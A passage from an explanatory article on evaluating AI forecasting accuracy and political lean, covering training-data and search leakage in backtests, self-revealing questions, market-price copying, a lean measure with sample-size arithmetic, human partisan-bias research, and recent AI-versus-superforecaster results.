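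The mistake seems to have done little harm. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the other Claude models on those markets, and all four had slightly worse Brier scores on markets from before 2025 than on later ones, so a model could know about the period without knowing how the markets resolved. But heavily traded markets were no harder than lightly traded ones for the Claude models before the cutoff and harder after it, as one would expect if the models remembered famous events. Many political disputes concern such events, so memory could affect scores on those questions too.

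### Telling a model to forget

If a model could set aside what it knows, testers could use decades of old political questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the models to use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023. About 200 of the Metaculus questions they used resolved before every model's cutoff, and about 275 resolved after all the cutoffs.

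Without that instruction, the models' Brier scores averaged about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%.

Two checks suggest that the gap is not simply due to the new questions being harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus did about equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new. The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

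A tester can't catch this leakage by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, more than 98% of it didn't mention later events, yet the scores benefited from hindsight. Models trained to reason at length wrote slightly cleaner explanations than the others but had a larger remaining gap.

Some researchers have instead trained new models only on text from before a chosen date, in one case 1930. This keeps later outcomes out of the training data, but it tests a different model from the one people use.

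### Search results from after the forecast date

Many backtests let the model search the web and rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. Paleka and colleagues found a result dated January 2024 that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October 2024. Search rankings can leak later information even when the dates are right. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

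In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages that contain later information. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the date filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. An AI judge then graded each page for information from after that day.

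| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The judge gave exactly the same grade as a human on 76% of 134 sampled pages, so these figures are estimates, but the examples are easy to verify. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017, to which its editors had added launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar that linked to news of a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, a reader can tell that there was none by 2024.

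The researchers then gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 both without pages and with pages free of later information, but 0.11 with pages that contained major clues. A tester who didn't know about the clues would have concluded that search improved the model's forecasting from poor to good.

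El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen archive of pages saved before the forecast date. Ma and colleagues keep the live web but add a second filter, an AI model that reads each search result and removes those with information from after that date. The filter is not given the question or the answer, so it cannot favour evidence that supports the correct answer. When they switched it off for four models answering 300 questions, the models' scores rose by 12.7 to 16.4 points on a 100-point scale. Each increase was larger than the 11.0-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in their main comparison.

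Leakage explains only part of that rise, because the filter discards more than half of the search results, including some legitimate ones, such as schedules of future events. It also misses some leaks, which a later audit found in 1.37% of 10,000 filtered results. Filtering can still affect scores more than the choice of model does, so scores from backtests with different filters are not comparable.

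### Questions that reveal their own answers

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest in 2025 could include the question. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows that it is 2025 and that the tester already has the answer can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

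Political questions are often about whether something will happen before a deadline. "Will Congress repeal the tariff before 2030?" can enter a backtest in 2026 only if Congress has already repealed it. A set with many such questions would reward models that expect change and make them look well informed about politics.

Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Danny Halawi and others, which covers questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. In a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and others, the share was at least 10%. The remedy is to admit a question only if every possible answer could have been known by the test date. Under that rule, the question about repealing the tariff would have to wait until 2030, whatever Congress did.

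Questions written after the event have a related problem. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so the answers to questions based on their articles tend to be "yes". One dataset generated from news articles includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance, so the answer is almost certainly "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model to answer such questions from their wording alone. It was right more than 80% of the time on that dataset's yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. On questions that people had written in advance for Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, it was right 55% and 59% of the time.

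### Writing questions before the event

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoids these leaks by using only questions about the future. Its software updates a bank of questions every night from nine sources. Four supply market questions, and the software takes only those with plenty of activity. The other five supply dataset questions and include Yahoo's share prices and a register of armed conflicts and protests.

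The software generates the dataset questions from templates, such as "Will this country have more protests in the 30 days before a given date than its monthly average over the past year?" Forecasters answer for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time for people to answer on the model's behalf.

Templates take little work to use and leave little room for political bias, but they cover few subjects. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of an early version of the question bank. Half of its 6,402 questions came from the conflict register, and all 335 questions classed as politics and governance came from the markets.

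In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web access to write more varied questions. They started in autumn 2025 with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. One agent proposed up to seven questions from each text and another added precise criteria, producing 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous, and possible to resolve automatically. After these checks and removing duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, on subjects such as government policy, court cases, the economy and the war in Gaza. All were due to resolve by the end of the year.

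In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. To check the results, a human expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand. Three had no valid answer, for example because a government shutdown had stopped data collection. From this the researchers estimate that about 96% of their questions were sound, compared with roughly 92% of those on Metaculus. The agents had resolved four of the 100 incorrectly, which suggests an accuracy of about 95%.

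With a sample of 100, the true share of unsound questions could plausibly be from 1% to 8%, and the error rate from 2% to 10%. But other experts rejected 8% of a sample of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting. Still, the system makes large live tests practical. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

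The researchers also saved the evidence their agents had gathered in October 2025 so that later models could forecast from the same material. One of these models was Gemini 3 Pro, released near the end of the year. Under the release-date rule, it should not have answered the questions that resolved before its release.

### Copying the market price

A model in a live test cannot see the outcome, but it may still see other people's forecasts. ForecastBench supplies these forecasts by design. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the deadline. The superforecasters saw these prices too.

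Dominus worked out in August 2026 what a forecaster would score by simply repeating that price. The market's price on the day of the deadline had an average Brier score of 0.0769, and the older price that forecasters saw was worse by about 0.0076. On the Brier Index, the copier would therefore score

(1 − √0.0845) × 100 ≈ 70.9

The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The models would have scored higher still by repeating the price unchanged.

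Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly worse and none was demonstrably better. The post describes the market price used here as the one forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the more accurate price from the day of the deadline, which none of them received. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no better than the copier's 70.9.

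One anonymous entry came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus acknowledges that resembling the market price does not prove copying. Two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree, and outside teams do not publish what their models saw.

If a model copies market prices, a political test measures the traders' lean instead of the model's, though copying does no harm when the goal is an accurate number. Suppose traders give an average of 60% to a set of claims that Democrats favour, and 50% of the claims come true. A model that repeats the prices will appear to lean towards the Democrats by ten percentage points, though the error is the traders'. A model with a strong lean of its own would look neutral if it copied an accurate market. Since ForecastBench's political questions have come from markets, its scores are a poor guide to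 what a model would tell someone who asks about a tariff without quoting the odds.

The tester should therefore withhold the market price. Even then, the training data may contain people's forecasts, because they may have debated the question online for years. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad on which people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Newly written questions are safer, since many of them have no market.

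A model with web access can also look up the market price. The tester should record one forecast made without search and another made with search that excludes betting and forecasting sites, keep a copy of every page the model read, and save the market price separately for comparison. The forecast without search is the best evidence of what the model learned in training, while the one with search is closer to what many users receive.

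Ye and colleagues used most of this design in a backtest. They gave nine small and medium-sized models 216 Polymarket questions without the prices, and ran each model with and without access to a frozen archive of Reddit posts. Access improved the Brier score of eight of the nine. The sample is biased in favor of access, because the researchers kept only questions that an AI model that knew the outcomes judged to be well covered by the archive. Their filters also did not remove posts that quote betting odds.

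Across the eight models with detailed records, search corrected 16 more answers about sport than it spoiled, but on elections and politics it spoiled seven more than it corrected. Search did the most harm in entertainment, where models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would top the charts. Partisans' enthusiasm for a candidate or a policy could mislead a model in the same way. If a model's forecasts favour one party only when it can search, the lean likely comes from the material it found, but if they also favour that party without search, it probably comes from training.

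## Measuring a political lean from forecasting errors

The Brier score cannot show which party a model's errors favour, so a tester needs another measure. One comes from research on human forecasters, whose errors often correlate with their politics.

### Political charge and forecaster bias

IARPA, which sponsored the tournament that Tetlock's team won, later offered prizes totalling $250,000 for better ways of predicting world events. According to ExecutiveGov, entrants could use a stream of forecasts from hundreds of people, and the agency used the Brier score to evaluate their results. HeroX, which hosted the contest, lists five overall winners, all under pseudonyms, after 304 scored questions. One contestant has since written that he won partly by correcting for forecasters' political biases, and has proposed measuring language models' biases in the same way. His win can't be confirmed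 from the HeroX list because it gives only pseudonyms, but readers can judge the method without knowing whether he won.

He models the political part of a forecaster's error as a product:

Error of forecaster i on question j = Cⱼ × Bᵢ

Cⱼ is the question's political charge, meaning how far and in which direction it divides forecasters of different politics. Bᵢ is the forecaster's bias. The charge is large for a question about whether inflation will rise under President Trump, but near zero for one about rain in Paris tomorrow, so even a strong partisan makes almost no political error on the rain question.

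Suppose three people answer four questions while a Republican is president. The numbers in brackets are the differences from the average forecast, in percentage points.

| Question | Ann | Bob | Cal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will inflation exceed 3%? | 70% (+20) | 60% (+10) | 20% (−30) | 50% |
| Will it rain in Paris tomorrow? | 40% (0) | 40% (0) | 40% (0) | 40% |
| Will illegal border crossings fall? | 30% (−20) | 40% (−10) | 80% (+30) | 50% |
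| Will unemployment exceed 5%? | 40% (+10) | 35% (+5) | 15% (−15) | 30% |

Nobody has told the tester the charges or the biases. A technique called matrix factorisation estimates both from the numbers in brackets. A simple version works like this:

1. Guess the biases, say 1 for Ann, 0 for Bob and −1 for Cal.
2. Keep the biases fixed and find the charge for each question that best reproduces its row, in the sense of the smallest squared differences. This gives 25 for inflation, 0 for rain, −25 for border crossings and 12.5 for unemployment.
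3. Keep those charges fixed and find the bias that best reproduces each person's column. This gives 0.8 for Ann, 0.4 for Bob and −1.2 for Cal.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

One round is enough in this simple example. Multiplying the inflation charge of 25 by the three biases gives +20, +10 and −30, and the other rows match too. Real forecasts contain noise and gaps, so the fit is only approximate. The contestant also allows each question several charges and each forecaster several biases, which would let someone's views on trade differ from their views on foreign policy. He then subtracts charge times bias from every forecast, including those on questions that are still open.

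The table contains no outcomes, and adding them would not change the numbers in brackets. If inflation exceeds 3%, the three errors (forecast minus outcome) are −30, −40 and −80 points. They average −50, and subtracting that average leaves +20, +10 and −30 again. These numbers measure only disagreement. They show that Cal is on the opposite side of the average from Ann and further from it, but not whether the average is right. If events keep turning out as Cal expects, Ann and Bob have the larger errors.

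The arithmetic also doesn't determine which end is left and which is right. Reversing the sign of every charge and every bias leaves all the products unchanged, so someone has to label the ends. The main pattern of disagreement might not even be political. For example, it could separate cautious forecasters from bold ones. A tester should check the estimated biases against what the forecasters say about their own politics.

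### Defining the lean

A tester who wants to examine a single model can use a simpler measure. Let p be the model's forecast and o the outcome, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let c be +1 if "yes" favours the left and −1 if "yes" favours the right. Then

Lean = the mean of c(p − o)

Here, an outcome favours the left if it matches what people on the left expect, even if they would not welcome it. For example, high inflation after a new tariff favours the tariff's opponents, even though they also pay the higher prices. A positive lean means that the model gives too high a probability to outcomes that favour the left, too low a probability to outcomes that favour the right, or both.

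Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to inflation above 3% and a 20% chance to a fall in border crossings, and both happen. The inflation question contributes 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, and the border question contributes −(0.20 − 1) = +0.80. The average is +0.25, but two questions are far too few to measure a lean. Over many questions, chance errors average out, so a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will have a lean close to zero.

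Perfect calibration can hide a lean. The model described earlier, which gave 70% to every claim, was calibrated overall, but 60% of the claims that Democrats favour came true and 80% of those that Republicans favour. Its lean is

½ × (0.70 − 0.60) − ½ × (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.10

The problem barely changes the Brier score. This model scores 0.210, while one that assigned 60% to the Democrats' claims and 80% to the Republicans' would score 0.200. A tester can find the lean by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each side's claims.

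The model in this example treated both sides identically. Its forecasts leaned left only because events favoured the right more often than it predicted. The same forecasts would lean right in a year when events favoured the left. A lean measured over one period is therefore weak evidence of a political slant. The evidence is much stronger if the lean persists through several periods and under presidents of both parties.

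"Yes" should also favour each side in an equal number of questions. If it favoured the left in 80 of 100 questions, a model that overrated the probability of every event by ten percentage points would show a lean toward the left of 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, whatever its politics. With 50 questions on each side, these errors would cancel out. Balance doesn't remove every non-political error, since a model that overrates the chance of good news will still tend to favour whichever party is in office.

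### Comparing two models

If two models answer the same questions, the outcomes drop out of the comparison:

Lean of A − lean of B = mean of c(p_A − o) − mean of c(p_B − o) = mean of c(p_A − p_B)

Suppose model A gives an average probability of 65% to events that favour the left and 55% to events that favour the right, while model B gives 58% and 60%. If there are equal numbers of each kind of event, A leans 0.06 further left than B (½ × 0.07 + ½ × 0.05). The tester can calculate this difference as soon as the models answer, and the outcomes don't change it.

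Which model's lean is closer to zero depends on how the events turn out. If 60% of the events on each side happen, A's lean is +0.05 and B's is −0.01, so B is closer. But if 65% of the events favouring the left and 55% of those favouring the right happen, A's lean is zero and B's is −0.06.

A developer could therefore check immediately whether a new version of a model has moved left or right of the old one, but would have to wait until the questions resolved to know whether the change was an improvement.

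### How many questions a test needs

Outcomes are noisy, so a model with no lean will rarely measure exactly zero. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a lean that isn't there, and want an 80% chance (called the test's power) of detecting one that is. If the questions are independent, the number required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ lean²

The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. An outcome with a 60% probability has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so detecting a lean of 0.05 requires 7.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0025, or about 750 questions. Detecting a lean of 0.10 requires about 190. The 335 questions on politics and governance in ForecastBench's early question bank would be enough to detect a lean of about 0.075, if they were all contested and independent.

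Comparing two models takes fewer questions because their forecasts vary less than outcomes do. If the gap between the two models' forecasts has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 70 questions are enough to detect a difference in lean of 0.05.

But political questions are seldom independent, because one election can decide many of them. A congressional election settles which party controls the House, and influences who chairs its committees, which bills pass and which investigations begin. It can also move economic data. If a tester had asked in October 2026 whether the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment would exceed 50 in November, whether its respondents' expected inflation rate would fall below 4% that month, and whether the Conference Board's index of consumer confidence would exceed 95, the election could have affected all three answers.

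Democrats then won the midterm elections, and all three answers were "yes". Xinhua's Russian-language report *Потребительские настроения в США улучшились после промежуточных выборов в Конгресс* (2026) says that the Michigan index rose from 48 to 51.5 and expected inflation fell from 4.7% to 3.7%, and it links the improvement in sentiment to the Democrats' victory. The Conference Board's index reached 103.3, when analysts had expected 92.4. Econbrowser's *November Confidence Boost Interpreted* (2026) attributes that jump to Democrats and independents, whose expectations rose sharply, presumably because of the elections. A tester who counted these as three independent successes or failures would be counting much the same event three times.

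Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the required number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between the errors within a group. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so detecting a lean of 0.05 takes about 2,800 questions instead of 750. Bosse and colleagues' automated system, which wrote questions on every kind of subject, produced 1,499 in one round.

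Writing more questions about the same event soon adds little. With a correlation of 0.3, a group of ten provides as much information as 2.7 independent questions, and a group of a thousand only as much as 3.3. If every question in a test depended on one election, with this same correlation, the standard error of the lean could not fall below 0.27, more than five times the lean the tester hoped to detect.

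This problem remains even with equal numbers of questions favouring each side. When Democrats win an election, many events that favour the left happen and many that favour the right do not. Both results make an honest forecaster who gave each party an even chance appear to lean right. Here too, the remedy is to test over several periods in which different parties win.

### Partisan forecasts by people

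Human forecasts show how large political biases can be. The financial news service MNI (2025) reported the inflation that Americans in the University of Michigan's survey expected over the following year:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Republicans | 3.6% | 0.1% |

Donald Trump won the presidency between the two surveys. In January the parties' inflation forecasts were 4.1 percentage points apart, so at least one had to be wrong by more than two points, whatever inflation turned out to be.

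Broader measures of economic mood divide in the same way. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* reports a three-month period in which Republicans' average sentiment was 55 index points above Democrats'. The gap between the top and bottom thirds of households by income was only 13 points. Political Wire's *How the Midterms Swing Each Party's Economic Feelings* (2026) quotes an Axios report that midterm elections used to affect mood much less than presidential ones, but that the shift in November 2026 was unusually sharp.

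Professional forecasters have more to lose from a bad forecast, and their partisan gap is smaller. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert studied the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, which publishes each forecaster's name. They used public records such as voter registrations and political donations to identify the economists' parties. According to Lakdawala's summary, the data cover nearly 40 years and more than 300 economists, though the team could not establish everyone's affiliation.

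When a Republican was president, Republican economists forecast economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did. The researchers could measure that gap from the forecasts alone, as a tester can when comparing two models. To find out which group was more accurate, they had to compare the forecasts with actual growth, and they found that the Republicans were less accurate under Republican presidents. They found no comparable gap in inflation forecasts, so a political bias on one economic question does not imply a bias on another.

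### Paying people to be accurate

People may say that the economy is doing badly because they believe it, or because they want to criticise the president, which political scientists call partisan cheerleading. Researchers can separate the two by paying for correct answers. Payment gives people who are only cheering a reason to stop, but it should make little difference to people who believe what they say.

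*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which paying participants substantially reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples of Americans about the economy in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Each survey had five questions on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They called an error congenial if it made the respondent's party look better and uncongenial if it made the party look worse, and defined partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. This measure is close to the lean defined above, but it ignores the size of the errors.

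Among people who received no payment for accuracy, 39.6% of answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. An offer of $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced the bias to 6.1 points. In 2008 the researchers also showed some people a message explaining that there were right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important. It worked about as well as money:

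| 2008 survey | Partisan bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No incentive | 9.9 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 3.8 |

These estimates have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so the true reductions could be much smaller or larger. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to increase the bias and halve the effect of the incentives, though the evidence for both was weak.

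Both studies concerned facts that people could already have known. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, tested forecasts. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, roughly half of whom had taken part before. Everyone forecast inflation for the coming year. A year later, some people would receive a fixed $4, and others would receive up to $10 depending on how close their forecast was to the official figure.

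Rholes and Wabitsch compared the full distributions of Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts and found that payment for accuracy reduced the distance between them by 75% before the election and 66% after it. Extreme answers accounted for much of this reduction. In March 2025, the mean inflation forecast without the incentive was 14.9% among Democrats and −1.6% among Republicans, but the medians were only 5.0% and 1.8%. With the incentive, the medians were 4.0% and 2.0%, so the gap between them shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0, a little over a third. Rholes and Wabitsch note that Peterson and Iyengar found a reduction of one third in 2021, on factual questions about subjects such as climate change and gun sales.

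Payment removes only part of the partisan gap, and its effect varies a good deal between studies. Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* presents Bullock and colleagues' results as evidence that weak incentives are a major cause of political irrationality. But payment also creates an artificial situation. Nobody pays voters for accuracy, so the unpaid answers may be a better guide to how people behave in an election.

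The wording of a question also matters. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* describes a widespread view among political scientists that people make up many survey answers on the spot instead of reporting settled beliefs. In *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*, Comerford and Soll (2025) found that Democrats and Republicans agree more about economic trends when they rate the present and the future separately than when they say directly whether things will improve. In one of their studies, during the 2012 recovery, 39% of people who answered the direct question expected the economy to get worse, but only 6% of those who gave separate ratings rated the future lower than the present. They suggest that people asked the direct question answer an easier one, about whether the economy is good or bad now.

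A tester cannot pay a language model for accurate answers, but can stress accuracy in the prompt, or mention the president in only some versions of a question. If the model's lean shrinks when the prompt stresses accuracy, its ordinary answers may imitate the partisan talk in its training text. If the lean stays the same, changing the prompt is unlikely to remove it.

### Who decides which side an outcome favours

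Someone has to assign c before a tester can calculate any lean. One method is to ask judges, ideally from both parties, which side a "yes" would favour. On a question about tariffs and prices, the judges only have to agree that opponents of tariffs expect them to raise prices, which is easier than deciding, as an arbiter must, whether they do.

A simple rule for deciding which party an error favors can still misclassify some questions. Prior and colleagues normally counted an answer that exaggerated an economic problem as congenial to Democrats, since a Republican was president. They reversed this for a question about how many people were liable for the estate tax, which falls on large inheritances. Republicans argue that the tax affects many families and businesses, so an overestimate supports their case. A judge who didn't know that argument could easily have assigned the wrong sign.

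Random mistakes in c make a lean look smaller than it is. If judges assign the wrong sign to 10% of the questions, those questions cancel out another 10%, and a true lean of 0.05 looks like 0.04. The tester would then need about 1,200 independent questions to detect it, instead of 750. Mistakes that consistently help one party are worse, because they can make a lean appear where none exists.

The contestant's method infers c from disagreement instead. The tester recruits Democrats and Republicans, collects their forecasts, and sets c to +1 if the Democrats give "yes" the higher average probability and −1 if the Republicans do. This requires no judgement about what each party is supposed to think. It also measures how divisive a question is, so the tester can give more weight to the questions that divide people most. Replacing c with the full charge C gives an estimate of the model's bias:

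B = ΣC(p − o) ÷ ΣC²

If C is the Democrats' average forecast minus the Republicans', and the truth lies midway between them on average, a typical Democrat has a B of +0.5 and a typical Republican has a B of −0.5. A model with a B of +0.25 would be halfway between neutral and a typical Democrat.

Measuring disagreement between the parties' forecasts can also reveal questions that only look political. People who expect Trump's tariffs to raise prices may also expect his administration to manipulate the inflation figures. These two expectations pull a Democrat's forecast of the official figure in opposite directions, so the parties' forecasts might hardly differ, even though a judge would say that a high figure favours the left. When a critic raised this case, the contestant replied that such a question would have a charge near zero, and that the tester would need more questions to compensate.

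The weakness of this method is that it needs many people. Suppose 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans answer a question, and the forecasts within each party have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the parties is then five points. If the true gap is also five points, the measured gap will have the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Partisan cheerleading also makes questions seem more divisive than they are, so the study should pay panelists for accuracy.

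With either method, the tester has to set c when the models make their forecasts. The party that expected higher inflation changed between October 2024 and January 2025, so a sign taken from the October survey would have been wrong three months later. A sensible compromise is to have judges from both parties assign the signs, check them against a paid panel, and drop any question on which the two methods disagree.

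Neither method can show which forecasts are politically neutral. Independents' forecasts can't replace outcomes as the neutral standard, because independents do not always stay between the two parties. *The widening gap between political affiliation and consumer sentiment* (University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, 2025) reports that Joanne Hsu, who directs the Michigan survey, considers independents a better gauge of sentiment than partisans and has found that their confidence tends to fall between the two parties' under three successive administrations. But in Rholes and Wabitsch's surveys, independents' inflation forecasts were closer to the Republicans'. After the 2026 midterms, their economic expectations moved with the Democrats' while the Republicans' moved the other way, according to Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026). A model that matched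 the independents would have appeared neutral by that standard both times, whether or not its forecasts were accurate.

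## What the scores show about models on political questions

Most tests of AI forecasting measure accuracy across many subjects. The best systems now do about as well as skilled human forecasters on that measure. There is much less evidence about their accuracy on political questions alone, and even less about which side their errors favour.

### Models against the best human forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

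"Statistically indistinguishable" means a test failed to detect a difference in accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. But a test can miss a real difference when the estimates are imprecise, and the institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

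The human forecasts date from July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that improve every few months with a two-year-old snapshot of human forecasting. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, although research from the original forecasting tournaments found that teams beat individuals. These objections suggest that the benchmark understates superforecasters' ability, but they don't show by how much. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which Good Judgment expects to "merely reset the clock" unless the design also changes.

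Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems rely on market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It cites a Financial Times backtest of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and listed market trackers among its main sources. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had fallen below 90%. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because a correct forecast at 100% has a Brier score only 0.01 better than one at 90%.

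Dominus provides a more informative comparison, in which Cassi's system had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's on market questions (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters' advantage was 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Neither result is statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons. Dominus argues that these two comparisons need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had scored well on much the same questions.

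Good Judgment also notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the models "by a large margin" in its quarterly contests. That margin has since almost disappeared. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The bots' results against the professionals had been much worse a year earlier:

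| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 57%, and 0.26 points is the difference between 70% and 69.8%. The summer result is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so either side could be ahead by about six. For spring, Metaculus gives a narrower interval, from 4.9 points behind the professionals to 2.4 points ahead.

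The professionals still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies to a small group of well-built systems.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He attributes the improvement to how much research the models can do. For one question, the company's agent read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's election board. He also cautions that recent tournament successes are more like exhibition results than strict comparisons.

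These results come from specialised systems with access to search, and a chatbot answering a voter's question may do less research. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of political lean. In a test where one question in ten is political, a model that overstated the probability of every outcome favouring one party by five percentage points would worsen its overall Brier score by only about 0.00025.

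### Accuracy on political questions

In their study of Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues give separate scores for politics and geopolitics. The models saw only the question, with no search results or market price, so the forecasts reflect what they had learned in training. These are the Brier scores for questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, with the number of questions in brackets:

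| Model | All subjects | Politics | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.183 (64) | 0.147 (34) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.165 (48) | 0.138 (28) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.179 (64) | 0.102 (34) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.219 (64) | 0.229 (34) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.220 (64) | 0.149 (34) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.205 (64) | 0.143 (34) |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Alibaba makes Qwen. Both companies have since released newer ones.

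Politics looks about as difficult as the other subjects, but 64 questions are too few to say much more. If scores on political questions vary as much as scores in general, each figure in the politics column has a margin of error of about 0.05. The geopolitics scores are even less certain. Opus 4.6 did much worse there than the older Opus 4.1, but about five confident mistakes would account for the difference.

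The low geopolitics scores may not reflect much skill. Qwen2.5 7B, which did worse overall than always stating the base rate, scored 0.149 on geopolitics. This suggests that most of those questions had the same answer, which makes a low score easy to get. Checking this would require the base rate for each subject, but Li and colleagues compare the models only with the base rate for the whole set.

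The sample is also too small to measure political lean. With 64 independent questions, a tester could reliably detect a lean only if the average error in one side's favour was about 17 percentage points or more. For the 48 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered, the threshold is 20 points. Li and colleagues did not set out to measure lean or record which side each outcome would favour.

The four Claude models also tended to err on the same questions. The correlation between their squared errors averaged 0.75 on the later questions and 0.53 on questions from before 2025. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models making similar, cautious forecasts about unfamiliar events. The models might share a political lean in the same way.

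### A possible mistake in measuring overconfidence

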